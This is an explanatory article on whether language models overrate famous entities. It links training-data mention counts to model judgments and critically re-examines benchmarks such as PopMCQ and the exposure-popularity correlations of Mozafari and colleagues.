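# Do language models overrate the famous? Popularity bias in judgments, recommendations and forecasts

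## What does it mean for a language model to favour the famous?

Popularity bias in a language model is a tendency to give an entity's fame more weight in a judgment than it deserves as evidence. An entity is anything with a name that can be counted in text, such as a person, place, company, product, book or university. The bias is easiest to see when the right answer is a plain fact. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the example of whether France or Brazil is larger. In the text they searched, which was used to train the open model OLMo-2, France appears 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million. A model that judged by mentions would answer France, but Brazil is about fifteen times larger, at 8.51 million square kilometres to France's roughly 552,000.

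A good model usually avoids this mistake. The largest OLMo-2 model gets about 85% of such country comparisons right by the end of its main training. But people also ask models which headphones to buy, which researchers lead a field, which shares to hold and who will win an election. A few names fill much of the text on these subjects too, and there is no reference work to check the answers against. Finding out whether models favour those names is much easier than finding out whether they favour them more than the facts warrant.

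### How names get into a model

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. At first these probabilities are close to random. In the stage of training called pretraining, software works through an enormous body of text, compares the model's probabilities at each point with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any passage plausibly. Most of its factual knowledge comes from pretraining, because stored facts help it predict text, such as the word after "the capital of France is".

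After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on much less material. They show it sample questions with good answers. People or other programs then score its replies, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. This later training starts from probabilities that the pretraining text has already shaped.

Mentions are spread very unevenly in that text. In the OLMo-2 corpus, China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg, which is far from the least mentioned country, 6.8 million. Across the 215 countries and territories that Chan and colleagues counted, the most mentioned appears about 8,600 times as often as the least. Words in general follow the same pattern, known as Zipf's law, in which a few are very common and the great majority are rare. Individual people are mentioned less often than countries.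 In a sample of about a billion tokens, the most mentioned country appeared 165,998 times and the most mentioned person 9,598 times, while some people on the list never appeared. The great majority of entities have few mentions each, and together they are called the long tail.

An entity's pretraining exposure is the number of times its names occur in the pretraining text. Ambiguous names complicate the count, since "us" sometimes means the United States but is usually a pronoun. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) used a separate model to remove ambiguous names before comparing 2,000 entities in a corpus of 7.4 trillion tokens.

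Popularity, unlike exposure, is how well known an entity is in the world, and researchers usually estimate it from Wikipedia page views. Exposure and page views mostly rank entities in the same order. Mozafari and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.76 across five types of entity, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Among the 200 least mentioned entities of each type, the correlation was only 0.10. Some of that drop would occur in any narrow slice of a ranking, but page views are still a poor substitute for exposure among rarely mentioned entities. Exposure and popularity can also diverge over time, because popularity keeps changing after a model's training text ends. Mozafari and colleagues give the example of Greenland, whose popularity rose after that date.

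Salience is how readily an entity comes up in a model's output because of its prominence in the training data. For example, a model asked to name a river is more likely to name the Nile than the Bega.

### When fame is a good clue

Going by fame is often sensible, and psychologists have a well-developed theory of when it is sensible for people. In *Models of Ecological Rationality*, Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked a small group of Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego. All of the Germans did, although they knew much less about American cities. They had all heard of San Diego, but about half had never heard of San Antonio.

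The rule that would produce the Germans' answers is the recognition heuristic: if you recognise one of two objects and not the other, infer that the recognised one has the higher value on whatever the question is about. It works only on a condition, which is that recognition must correlate with the quantity in question. Goldstein and Gigerenzer measure this by the recognition validity,

α = R / (R + W).

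The rule's validity is R/(R + W), calculated over all the pairs in which a person recognises exactly one object. R is the number of pairs where the rule gives the right answer, and W is the number where it gives the wrong one. At a validity of 0.5, the rule does no better than a coin toss.

For city names, the correlation between recognition and size comes largely from the news. Goldstein and Gigerenzer counted articles in the *Chicago Tribune* that mentioned each of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked 67 Chicago residents which of the cities they had heard of. Newspaper mentions correlated with population at 0.70 and with recognition at 0.79, while population and recognition correlated at only 0.60. Recognition followed newspaper coverage more closely than it followed population, and fewer people recognised large cities with little coverage, such as Essen and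 Dortmund, than the cities' size would suggest.

Relying on fame can even be more accurate than relying on knowledge. Suppose someone recognises 50 of the 100 largest German cities and has to pick the larger city in every possible pair. In about half the pairs they recognise only one city, and choosing it is right 80% of the time (a recognition validity of 0.8). In a quarter they recognise both and pick the larger 60% of the time. In the remaining quarter they recognise neither and have to guess. Their expected score is 0.505 × 0.8 + 0.247 × 0.6 + 0.247 × 0.5, or nearly 68%. Someone who recognises all 100 cities but is no better at comparing them scores 60%.

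Language models have a similar clue. Across countries, mentions in the OLMo-2 corpus correlate with land area at r = 0.62 when both are on logarithmic scales, so picking the more mentioned country as the larger one beats guessing. But this only loosely matches the recognition heuristic, which depends on whether a name is recognised at all. France and Brazil both appear in the corpus more than 60 million times, so a model going by mentions can only compare how often each appears, which seems to be a weaker clue. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, took up to 1,000 of the most popular entities of each of several kinds, paired them, and checked how often the one with more page views was also the larger.

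| Which is larger? | How often the recognised one is (Goldstein and Gigerenzer) | How often the more viewed one is (Lehmann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Cities, by population | 87% (20 largest in France) | 63% |
| Mountains, by height | 85% (10 highest) | 56% |
| Buildings, by height | 79% (10 tallest) | 50% |
| Rivers, by length | 69% (10 longest) | 61% |
| Countries, by population | – | 68% |
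| Chemical elements, by atomic number | – | 24% |

The columns are not directly comparable, because the middle one comes from 20 residents of Berlin and short lists of record-holders, but the gap is in the same direction in every row that has both figures. The last column also shows how much the link between fame and size depends on the question. Mount Everest is famous because it is the highest mountain, so fame and size go together there. Among well-known buildings, fame doesn't predict height. Among the elements, the more familiar ones tend to be lighter, because light elements such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen are common.

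People can also create name recognition deliberately. Goldstein and Gigerenzer note that a firm may prefer to buy it through advertising instead of improving its product. They produced a small version of the effect in the laboratory simply by repeatedly showing residents of Munich the names of American cities over several weeks. In the fourth week, participants compared cities they had first met in the experiment with cities entirely new to them, and chose the former as larger 74% of the time. In a later review, *The recognition heuristic* (2011), Gigerenzer and Goldstein distinguish recognising a name from evaluating whether that recognition is useful for the question at hand.

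### When the clue becomes a bias

Older research focuses on the failures. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one study, they played people recorded lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had the reverse. Of 99 listeners asked which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. Other listeners, asked to recall the names, remembered on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

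Availability concerns ease of recall, which comes in degrees, and in that respect it resembles salience in a language model more than recognition does. Research on recognition looks for cases where a shortcut works well, and research on availability looks for cases where it misleads. But the two agree more than their reputations suggest about how these shortcuts work. Tversky and Kahneman call availability an "ecologically valid clue", because frequent things are usually easier to recall. It can still mislead, because other factors, such as fame, also make things easier to recall.

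A judgment is biased towards the famous when it gives fame more weight than fame deserves as a clue, given everything else the judge has to go on. Among the pairs in the table, the better-known country is the more populous in 68% of cases, or odds of roughly two to one. Someone who knows nothing else about two countries should therefore pick the better-known one every time, and doing so is not a bias. Now suppose a second, independent piece of evidence favours the lesser-known country by four to one. Together, the two clues favour the lesser-known country by nearly two to one, so anyone who still picks the better-known one is giving fame too much weight. Someone who knows both populations should give fame no weight at all.

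This makes bias harder to demonstrate than influence. Lehmann and colleagues built a test in which fame pointed to the right answer in exactly half the pairs, and models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when fame pointed to the right answer. Fame therefore influenced their choices, but that alone doesn't establish a bias, because a sensible judge who had no other information and didn't know the pairs were balanced would behave the same way. The stronger evidence is that the models had better information. When the researchers asked for each entity's height or population separately, the models' numbers gave the correct order more often than their direct choices did. The models were therefore not using everything they knew when they chose directly, though fame was only one of the shortcuts they used instead.

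When a model states a probability instead of making a choice, it can also be judged on calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability are true. Suppose a model is given a hundred pairs of countries and each time puts a 90% probability on the better-known country being the more populous. If that is true of only 68 pairs, the model is badly calibrated on them.

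### Knowing more, naming more, rating higher

People conflate several things when they say a language model favours the famous. One is that the model knows more about them. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, uses popularity to estimate how hard a question is, on the grounds that training data is more likely to mention well-known entities, which makes models more likely to recall facts about them correctly. A model can have this gap in knowledge without preferring the famous.

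A model can appear to know more about a person just because it writes a longer answer. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) counts a name as recognised only if the model produces a specific fact it could not have guessed. An earlier version of the scoring gave credit for coverage, and Chinese prompts seemed to elicit much more knowledge of people with Chinese names, but they had only drawn longer answers. Under the stricter rule, switching language changed no group's recognition rate by more than 0.04.

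Naming the famous more often is a matter of salience, and it shows up in errors as well as in lists of suggestions. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that in roughly 40% to 70% of wrong answers, the entity the model named was more popular than the correct one. This range is hard to interpret without knowing how often a wrong answer picked at random would be more popular than the correct one. If that happened half the time, the lower end of the range would be unremarkable. In any case, a model that gives a famous name when it lacks the answer has not rated that name as better than another.

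Popularity bias proper means rating the famous higher than they deserve. It can occur even when the question supplies both names, so that neither has to be recalled, and the facts about both. The other tendencies can still contribute to it. Goldstein and Gigerenzer describe a judge who counts the points in favour of each option and picks the one with more. Nobody can list points in favour of something they have never heard of, so this judge never prefers an unknown option to a known one, despite not considering fame itself. A model that tallied merits in this way would overrate well-documented entities because it could list more points in their favour. Supplying the missing facts about the obscure option should then close the gap. If the famous option keeps its advantage when the facts on both sides are equal, the model is giving weight to the name itself.

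## How is the bias measured, and which measurements mislead?

To test whether a model gives weight to a name itself, researchers need a measure of each entity's fame and a comparison that separates fame from merit. A poor choice of either can make an unbiased model look biased or hide a real bias. PopMCQ, a large multiple-choice test published in 2026, reports a very strong bias towards popular answers. Most of that result comes from the test's design, but a few of its findings are harder to attribute to it.

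### Numbers that stand in for fame

Most studies measure popularity by Wikipedia page views, which are public, cover nearly every well-known entity and don't depend on any particular model. But page views count readers, while a language model learns from what people write. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026), which introduces PopMCQ, checked how much this matters by measuring the probability that each of 22 models assigned to an entity's name with no question around it. This probability correlated with page views at 0.70 on average. The correlation was lowest, at 0.51, for a model with half a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and highest, at 0.85, for one with 32 billion. Page views are therefore a better guide to how familiar an entity is to a large model than to a small one.

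Page views are also an imperfect guide to what people find familiar. *TriviaHG* (Mozafari, Jangra and Jatowt, 2024) used them to estimate how well known the entities in a quiz hint are. The *HintEval* software toolkit (Mozafari, Piryani and colleagues, 2025), which PopMCQ uses, includes a score of this kind. When twenty people rated 2,214 hints, their familiarity ratings had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the automatic scores.

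A long average can also hide short bursts of attention. PopMCQ uses monthly page views from January 2015 to December 2024. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* reports that models' recognition of 258 news events depended on the peak of public attention, not its duration. An event that filled the news for one week could have a low ten-year average, and every model might still recognize it.

QRank, a public ranking of entries in the Wikidata database, adds up page views across Wikipedia's language editions and its sister projects. This helps with entities that are famous mainly outside the English-speaking world, but QRank still measures only readership.

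Counts of names in the training text are closer to what a model learned from. But the makers of most commercial models keep that text secret, so researchers count names in an open corpus and assume the secret one is similar. Simple counts also treat "flu" and "influenza" as different things. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, avoided this by retrieving passages related to a question's options and matching each passage to the option closest in meaning. The resulting measure did not reliably match how recognisable people found the terms, possibly because writers leave out what everyone knows. The paper cites earlier work in which texts mentioned "green banana" more often than "yellow banana".

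Citation counts, the obvious measure of a scholar's fame, are a weak guide to whether language models recognise that scholar. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, citation counts and related measures explained only about a fifth of the variation in whether 36 models recognised a researcher. Models recognise named tools and methods much more often than the people behind them. On average, 87% of the models recognised an open-source software project, 40% an ordinary working researcher and 9% a person on the author list of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. Someone can collect citations as one of many authors of a celebrated report without becoming known to models. Citations are also used to measure merit, and a study that uses them for merit can't also use them for fame.

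Market share has the same double role for products. A headphone brand may sell well because it is famous, or it may be famous because its headphones are good. Market share can also greatly understate how well known a brand is. A maker of expensive sports cars can be famous worldwide with a tiny share of the car market.

### What different kinds of study can show

The simplest studies rank entities by fame and by a model's ratings, then measure the correlation between the two rankings. A strong correlation means the model rates famous entities higher, but those ratings may be correct, since good universities and restaurants tend to become famous.

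Researchers can check whether fame still predicts a model's ratings among entities of equal measured quality, but an imprecise measure accounts for only part of the real difference in quality. Suppose a famous restaurant and an obscure one have the same average score from ten reviews each. Luck can easily shift an average of ten reviews, so if famous restaurants are better on average, the famous one is probably still a little better. A model that rates it slightly higher may be right, but the study will count this as popularity bias.

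A counterfactual swap tests for bias without measuring quality. Researchers show the model the same product description or abstract twice, once under a famous name and once under an obscure one. Only the name differs, so it must cause any consistent difference in the ratings. Whether that difference is a mistake depends on what the text leaves out. A short product description rarely covers reliability, and a well-known manufacturer's record may be evidence about it. But if the model only has to judge how clearly a paragraph is written, the author's name should make no difference.

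Swaps have practical problems too. Names also carry information about a person's nationality, sex and age, so comparing one famous name with one obscure name is not enough to isolate the effect of fame. A model may also recognise a published abstract and identify the new name on it as false.

Balanced sampling, the method that Lehmann and colleagues used, suits questions with known answers. Fame points to the right answer in exactly half the pairs. Suppose a model simply goes by fame in a share *s* of the pairs, and in the rest uses what it knows and is right with probability *k*. Its accuracy is then

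*s* + (1 − *s*)*k* where fame points to the right answer, and
(1 − *s*)*k* where fame points to the wrong one.

The difference between the two is *s*, however much the model knows. If it goes by fame in 10% of pairs and is otherwise right 70% of the time, it scores 73% on the first kind of pair and 63% on the second. The method works only if both kinds are equally hard for a model that ignores fame. It measures the influence of fame but doesn't show that the influence is excessive.

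To judge whether a model gives fame the right weight, researchers need something outside the model to compare it with. Forecasts are the easiest case, because events eventually show whether a model's probabilities for famous candidates were too high. Recommendations are harder to judge. If a brand has 30% of the market and a model recommends it in 80% of its replies, the gap doesn't prove bias, because the right figure would be 100% if the brand were the best choice for everyone. Sales also reflect advertising and fame, so a model that recommended brands in proportion to their sales could still overrate the famous ones. Comparing recommendations with sales does show whether the model concentrates on a few brands more than buyers do, which matters to the other brands whether or not the model is biased.

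### How PopMCQ works

PopMCQ keeps each question and its right answer fixed and changes only the wrong options. Abdallah and colleagues took the questions from four existing sets: EntityQuestions (9,584), Natural Questions (1,050), MuSiQue (874, each taking several steps to answer) and WebQuestions (702). For each question, GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers of varying fame and rated how plausible each was.

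The researchers then gave every option a popularity score based on its page views. They divided the scores within each question by the highest one, so the most popular option always scores 1. They used a fixed rule to choose the distractors for six versions of each question, each with four options in random order. They tested 22 open models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and counted the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer.

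| Version | Distractors | Accuracy | High-popularity selection rate | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, baseline | Three chosen at random | 42.5% | 46.4% | −0.29 |
| S2, popular trap | The three most popular, all more popular than the right answer | 43.8% | 53.6% | −0.88 |
| S3, gradient | Three of decreasing popularity, all more popular than the right answer | 42.4% | 49.4% | −0.75 |
| S4, direct contest | The most popular and two of medium popularity | 40.1% | 48.6% | −0.57 |
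| S5, reverse control | Three less popular than the right answer | 43.3% | 55.9% | +0.19 |
| S6, none of the above | The most popular and the two least popular, with "None of the above" as the right answer | 14.5% | 56.3% | −0.48 |

The figures are averages over the 22 models and four question sets. Besides accuracy, the authors use three measures of bias. If *c* is the option that the model chooses and *r* is the right one, they are:

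- ρ = the rank correlation, across questions, between being right (1 if *c* = *r*, otherwise 0) and Pop(*c*), the popularity of the chosen option;
- high-popularity selection rate = the share of questions in which *c* is among the two most popular of the four options;
- popularity gap = the average of Pop(*c*) − Pop(*r*).

In one of the paper's examples, the right answer is Marie de' Medici, with a popularity of 0.356, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite chooses Marguerite of Valois, with a popularity of 1. The model gives Marguerite a probability of 27.6%, barely above the 25% each option would get if the probability were split evenly.

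Abdallah and colleagues conclude that models systematically prefer popular wrong answers to less popular right ones. They cite the strongly negative ρ in the popular trap, its change of sign in the reverse control, and a 66% rate of choosing popular but wrong answers in the trap. That rate is for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on MuSiQue, but the average over all models and question sets is 53.6%. They also propose a correction, PopDebias, which lowers the probabilities of popular options.

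The test's selection of questions makes popular answers more likely to be wrong. It includes a question only if GPT-4o supplied at least three wrong answers more popular than the right one, which excludes questions with very famous answers. On EntityQuestions, the right answer has a popularity below 0.1 in 53% of cases. In ordinary exams, however, familiarity is a useful clue to the right answer. Zotos and colleagues analysed university questions on biopsychology and immunopharmacology and a set of school science questions. They found that always choosing the option most prevalent in Wikipedia scored up to 9.0% above random guessing.

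### What random guessing would look like

In the popular trap, all three distractors are more popular than the right answer, so every error is a choice of something more popular, whatever the reason for it. A program that picked one of the four letters at random would be right 25% of the time, and 100% of its errors would be "popular" errors. The paper reports that, on questions the models could answer without seeing any options, 99.8% of errors went to a more popular option. It presents this as evidence of attraction to fame, but any set of errors in the trap would give a figure close to 100%.

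The negative correlation has the same cause. Suppose a program is right with probability *p*, and the options it chooses when right are all less popular than those it chooses when wrong. Rank its choices by popularity, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right choices fill the bottom of the ranking and have an average rank of *p*/2, while the wrong ones average (1 + *p*)/2. These averages always differ by one half. To turn that difference into a correlation, multiply it by the standard deviation of being right, √(*p*(1 − *p*)), and divide by the standard deviation of the ranks, 1/√12. The result is

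ρ = −√(3*p*(1 − *p*)).

Random guessing gives *p* = 0.25 and ρ = −0.75. In practice the separation isn't perfect, because the right answer to one question can be more popular than a distractor in another, and this pulls ρ towards zero. But the formula doesn't depend on why the program makes mistakes, so even a program that knows nothing about fame gets a strongly negative ρ.

Some of the published correlations are even more negative than that. Gemma-3-1B, a small model from Google, scored 24.8% on EntityQuestions in the trap, which is no better than guessing, and its ρ was −0.92. A correlation that negative is possible at that accuracy only if many of the choices tie in popularity, because ties reduce the spread of the ranks. If the three distractors always tied for first place, random guessing would give a ρ of about −0.99.

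The selection rates also suggest that options often tie in popularity. If every option had a different score, a model guessing at random would choose the third most popular one 25% of the time, and that choice would count as neither correct nor high-popularity. For Gemma-3-1B, accuracy and the high-popularity selection rate add up to 97.5%, which leaves only 2.5% for that option. The three distractors must therefore usually share the top score, or at least the second and third must tie, with all of them counting as highly popular. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's figures on MuSiQue similarly add up to 97.1%, and those of Meta's Llama-3-8B to 97.2%.

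The paper defines the selection rate without a rule for ties and gives the chance rate as 50%. When three distractors tie for the top score, the chance rate is 75%. The ties may come from the page-view score, since many famous entities would get the same maximum if the scoring caps very high page-view counts.

| Popular trap | Random guessing | Gemma-3-1B, EntityQuestions | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MuSiQue |
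|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | 24.8% | 31.1% |
| High-popularity selection rate | 50% without ties, 75% if all distractors tie | 72.7% | 66.0% |
| ρ | −0.75 without ties, −0.99 if all distractors tie | −0.92 | −0.89 |
| Popularity gap | Up to about 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

Gemma-3-1B scores almost the same as a guesser on every measure. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's selection rate of 66%, the figure in the paper's abstract, is lower than a guesser's would be with these ties. It almost entirely reflects the model's error rate, which is 68.9%.

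The same problem affects the paper's finding that bias persists as models grow. Within the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy in the trap rises from 37.4% for the smallest model to 57.8% for the largest, while ρ only moves from −0.895 to −0.845. The formula gives nearly the same ρ at both accuracies, so the design would produce a nearly constant ρ even in models whose answers didn't depend on fame.

The design of the questions also affects the calibration result. In the trap on MuSiQue, the models were about 52% confident in chosen options with a popularity above 0.7, but right only 3.5% of the time. For options with a popularity of 0.3 or less, they were 53% confident and right 46% of the time. But the questions were built so that an option near the top of the popularity scale is almost always wrong. A model can't detect this from a single question, and it wouldn't be true of ordinary questions.

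In the reverse control, the right answer is supposed to be the most popular option. Every error then picks something less popular, so random guessing would give a ρ of about +0.75. The design produces this positive sign, just as it produces the negative one in the trap. The published ρ is only +0.19, probably because many of the questions are not really reversed. When GPT-4o's list had too few suitable distractors for S3, S4 or S5, the baseline version was used instead. The average popularity gap in the reverse control on MuSiQue is +0.026, which would be impossible if the right answer were always the most popular option. Some of the questions must therefore be baseline questions, and probably many are, because so many of the right answers are obscure.

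### Accuracy and the authors' controls

Accuracy is a fairer test of whether popular distractors draw models away from right answers. If they do, accuracy should be lower with the trap than at baseline, because the questions and right answers are the same. For the open models it hardly changes. On MuSiQue, Llama-3-8B goes from 44.9% to 45.5%, Qwen2.5-7B from 41.0% to 42.0% and DeepSeek-V2-Lite from 31.2% to 31.1%. Averaged over all 22 models, accuracy rises from 44.9% to 51.0% on EntityQuestions, rises slightly on MuSiQue and Natural Questions, and falls only on WebQuestions, from 46.3% to 42.6%.

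Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous distractors can be easier to rule out because they may be less related to the question than randomly chosen ones. In their view, the bias affects which errors the models make rather than how many. But in the trap every wrong option is popular, so the errors there can't reveal a preference for popular names. The models may still be drawn to famous names, with the poor fit of those names hiding the effect, so the accuracy figures neither establish a bias nor rule one out.

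This explanation also limits what one of the authors' controls can show. To check that popular distractors were not simply more plausible, they compared page views with GPT-4o's plausibility ratings. The rank correlations were between 0.19 and 0.23, so popularity is not the same as plausibility. But if the famous distractors in the trap are easier to dismiss, as the authors propose, the trap and the baseline differ in something other than fame. A cleaner test would use famous and obscure distractors with the same plausibility rating.

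A second control tests whether the errors come from lack of knowledge. Five models answered the MuSiQue questions without any options. In the 1,529 cases where a model answered correctly, it chose the right option in the trap only 52.0% of the time, with results ranging from 33.5% for Gemma-2-9B to 65.0% for Microsoft's Phi-4. The models had just produced those answers themselves, which largely rules out ignorance as the explanation for these errors.

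This result doesn't show that fame is the explanation, though, because the paper gives no accuracy for the same questions with random distractors. If the models also got about half of those right, the problem would be with multiple-choice questions in general. Small models often handle the format badly, for instance by favouring a particular letter. A method that corrects for a preference for certain positions changed accuracy in the trap by less than two percentage points. That makes a letter preference a less likely explanation, but the comparison with random distractors is still needed.

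The third control counts questions that a model gets wrong in the trap but right in the reverse control. These make up 29.1% of all errors in the trap, which the paper presents as proof that many errors do not come from a lack of knowledge. Random guessing would produce a similar share, since a guesser that gets a question wrong once has a 25% chance of getting it right the next time. The baseline's random distractors also have almost the same effect as unpopular ones. Models were wrong in the trap but right in the reverse control on 14.8% of questions, and wrong in the trap but right in the baseline on 13.8%.

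Answers also change in the other direction. On EntityQuestions, the models averaged 51.0% accuracy in the trap and 44.6% in the reverse control. They were wrong only in the trap on 14.2% of the questions, so they must have been wrong only in the reverse control on about 20.6%. Changing the distractors clearly changes many answers, but on this set the models were right more often when the distractors were famous.

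Part of the test was repeated using the probability of the whole answer, not just its letter. The correlations were nearly the same, so they are unlikely to result from how the models' choices were scored, but the objection to ρ applies equally to both methods.

### Signs of a real preference

The best evidence of harm from popular distractors comes from stronger models. Abdallah and colleagues gave the 874 MuSiQue questions to several commercial models, and accuracy fell between the baseline and the trap:

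| Model | Baseline | Popular trap | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 65.1% | 58.7% | −6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 62.8% | 55.4% | −7.4 |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 70.1% | 64.5% | −5.6 |

With 874 questions, drops of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. They do not depend on ρ or on how ties are counted, and random guessing would produce no drop. The drops are consistent with these models having favored famous distractors, although the distractors may differ in other ways too.

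The right answer is always the least popular option in the trap, so no choice can be both right and among the two most popular. Accuracy and the high-popularity selection rate therefore can't add up to more than 100%, but they add up to 109.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 107.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 109.3% for o1-mini. At least one of the two columns must contain errors or follow a different definition. The fall in these models' accuracy is also odd, because accuracy rose slightly for most of the open models on the same questions, including Phi-4, one of the best, which went from 48.6% to 52.6%. The accuracy drops may well be real, but anyone relying on them should first recompute them from the individual answers.

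The direct contest, with one very popular distractor and two of medium popularity, lowers accuracy for the open models too. On MuSiQue, Llama-3-8B falls from 44.9% to 40.3% and Qwen2.5-7B from 41.0% to 34.8%. Averaged over the 22 models, accuracy drops by about 2 points on Natural Questions, 3 on MuSiQue and 5 on WebQuestions, but not at all on EntityQuestions, which supplies more than three quarters of all the questions. Three very popular distractors lower accuracy less than this mix does, which suggests that fame alone isn't responsible and that moderately well-known distractors are often more convincing.

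When "None of the above" is the right answer, models also choose it only 14.5% of the time on average, well below the 25% that guessing would give. Choosing it is a definite claim that the other three options are wrong, though the paper describes the low rate as a failure to admit uncertainty. The results vary widely between models. On MuSiQue, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose it 68.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B 3.2%, and Falcon-7B and Llama-3.2-1B never. Much of this variation probably reflects how each model handles that phrase.

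This version of the test does allow one fair comparison, because all three named options are wrong and they differ widely in popularity. According to the paper, models chose the most popular name 34% of the time and the right option 11% of the time. That leaves 55% for the two obscure names, an average of 27.5% each. Among the wrong choices alone, the famous name received about 38%, compared with the 33% expected if models had no preference. The more popular names were also slightly more plausible on average, which may explain some of the difference, so the preference for fame itself is at most about five percentage points.

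## Does the bias come from how often a name appears in the training data?

Early studies linked how often terms appear in training text to how accurate models are, but did not test whether models prefer what appears more often. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on multiplication. When the prompt included two worked examples, its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on the most common tenth of the numbers than on the least common tenth. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and more than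 55% when there were about 10,000. When they retrained a smaller model without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, its accuracy fell most on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured popularity by page views and found that bigger models improved mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, a 20-billion-parameter model scored 16% and the much larger GPT-3 scored only 19%.

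### Counting names in trillions of tokens

To find out whether frequency also shapes judgments, researchers have to count thousands of names in all of a model's training text. Ordinary text search is too slow for this. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that looking up 100 entities in Dolma, the 11 terabytes of text used to train the open OLMo models, took 20 hours. With an index built in advance, it took 20 minutes.

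*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes an index that can count how often a phrase appears in 1.4 trillion tokens in less than 20 milliseconds on average. The index uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All the places where "Luxembourg" begins are therefore next to each other in the list. The software finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the list, and the distance between the two gives the count. A list of a trillion positions needs only about 40 halvings. The index takes up three and a half times as much space as the text.

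The index counts strings, so researchers have to list each entity's names and add up their counts. Using the total seems right, because in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) it predicted the accuracy of the open model Pythia-12B better than the count for the exact name in the question did, though accuracy rose with both. Ambiguous names make the counts less reliable, and they can also lead models to make mistakes. Naous and Xu (2025) found in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* that models working in Arabic struggle with some very frequent names because the same word can have several senses.

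Counting how often two names occur together is less exact. According to *API Endpoint*, the documentation for Infini-gram's public service, the engine by default only looks for names within 100 tokens of each other. If either name has more than 50,000 matches, it estimates the count from a sample of documents, so joint counts for two famous names are usually estimates.

When a model's training text is secret, some evidence supports using counts from an open corpus instead. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to the same trivia questions in five large collections of web text. The rank correlations between collections ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, so what was common in one tended to be common in the others.

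### Do popularity judgments follow the counts?

Mozafari and colleagues used Infini-gram to index the 7.4 trillion tokens of training data for two open models, OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B, which have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They drew 5,000 entities of each of five types (people, places, organisations, works of art and products) from the Wikidata database, and kept the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest.

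They then had both models judge the entities' popularity in two ways. In the direct method, the model gave each entity a score from 0 to 1,000, and the researchers averaged three attempts. In the pairwise method, the model received two entities of the same type, chose the more popular one and briefly justified its choice. The researchers took the majority of three answers. Comparing all the pairs took about 4.8 million prompts.

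To turn the pairwise choices into a ranking, they used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for rating players from the results of their games. It gives each entity *i* a positive strength *s*ᵢ and assumes that the probability of *i* beating *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ).

An entity with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in three quarters of their contests. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. The method is most useful when some pairs never meet, because beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one. Here every entity apparently met every other of its type equally often, so counting wins would have produced the same order.

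The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with the number of mentions, averaged over the five types.

| Measure | All entities | Least mentioned 200 | Most mentioned 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| Direct scores, 7B model | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| Direct scores, 32B model | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| Pairwise choices, 7B model | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
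| Pairwise choices, 32B model | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that exposure in pretraining largely explains the models' popularity judgments, and that the judgments follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity. They also report that the link to exposure is stronger in larger models.

### What these correlations leave open

The overall figure of 0.795 looks much more impressive than the 0.308 and 0.509 within the two groups, and the main reason is the choice of entities. By keeping only the two extremes, the researchers left out 4,600 of the 5,000 entities of each type, including everything of middling fame. Suppose a judge can tell the 200 most mentioned entities from the 200 least mentioned, but ranks the entities within each group at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ranks average 0.25 in the lower group and 0.75 in the upper one. The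 variance between the groups is then 1/16 and the total variance of the ranks is 1/12, which gives a correlation of

(1/16) / (1/12) = 0.75.

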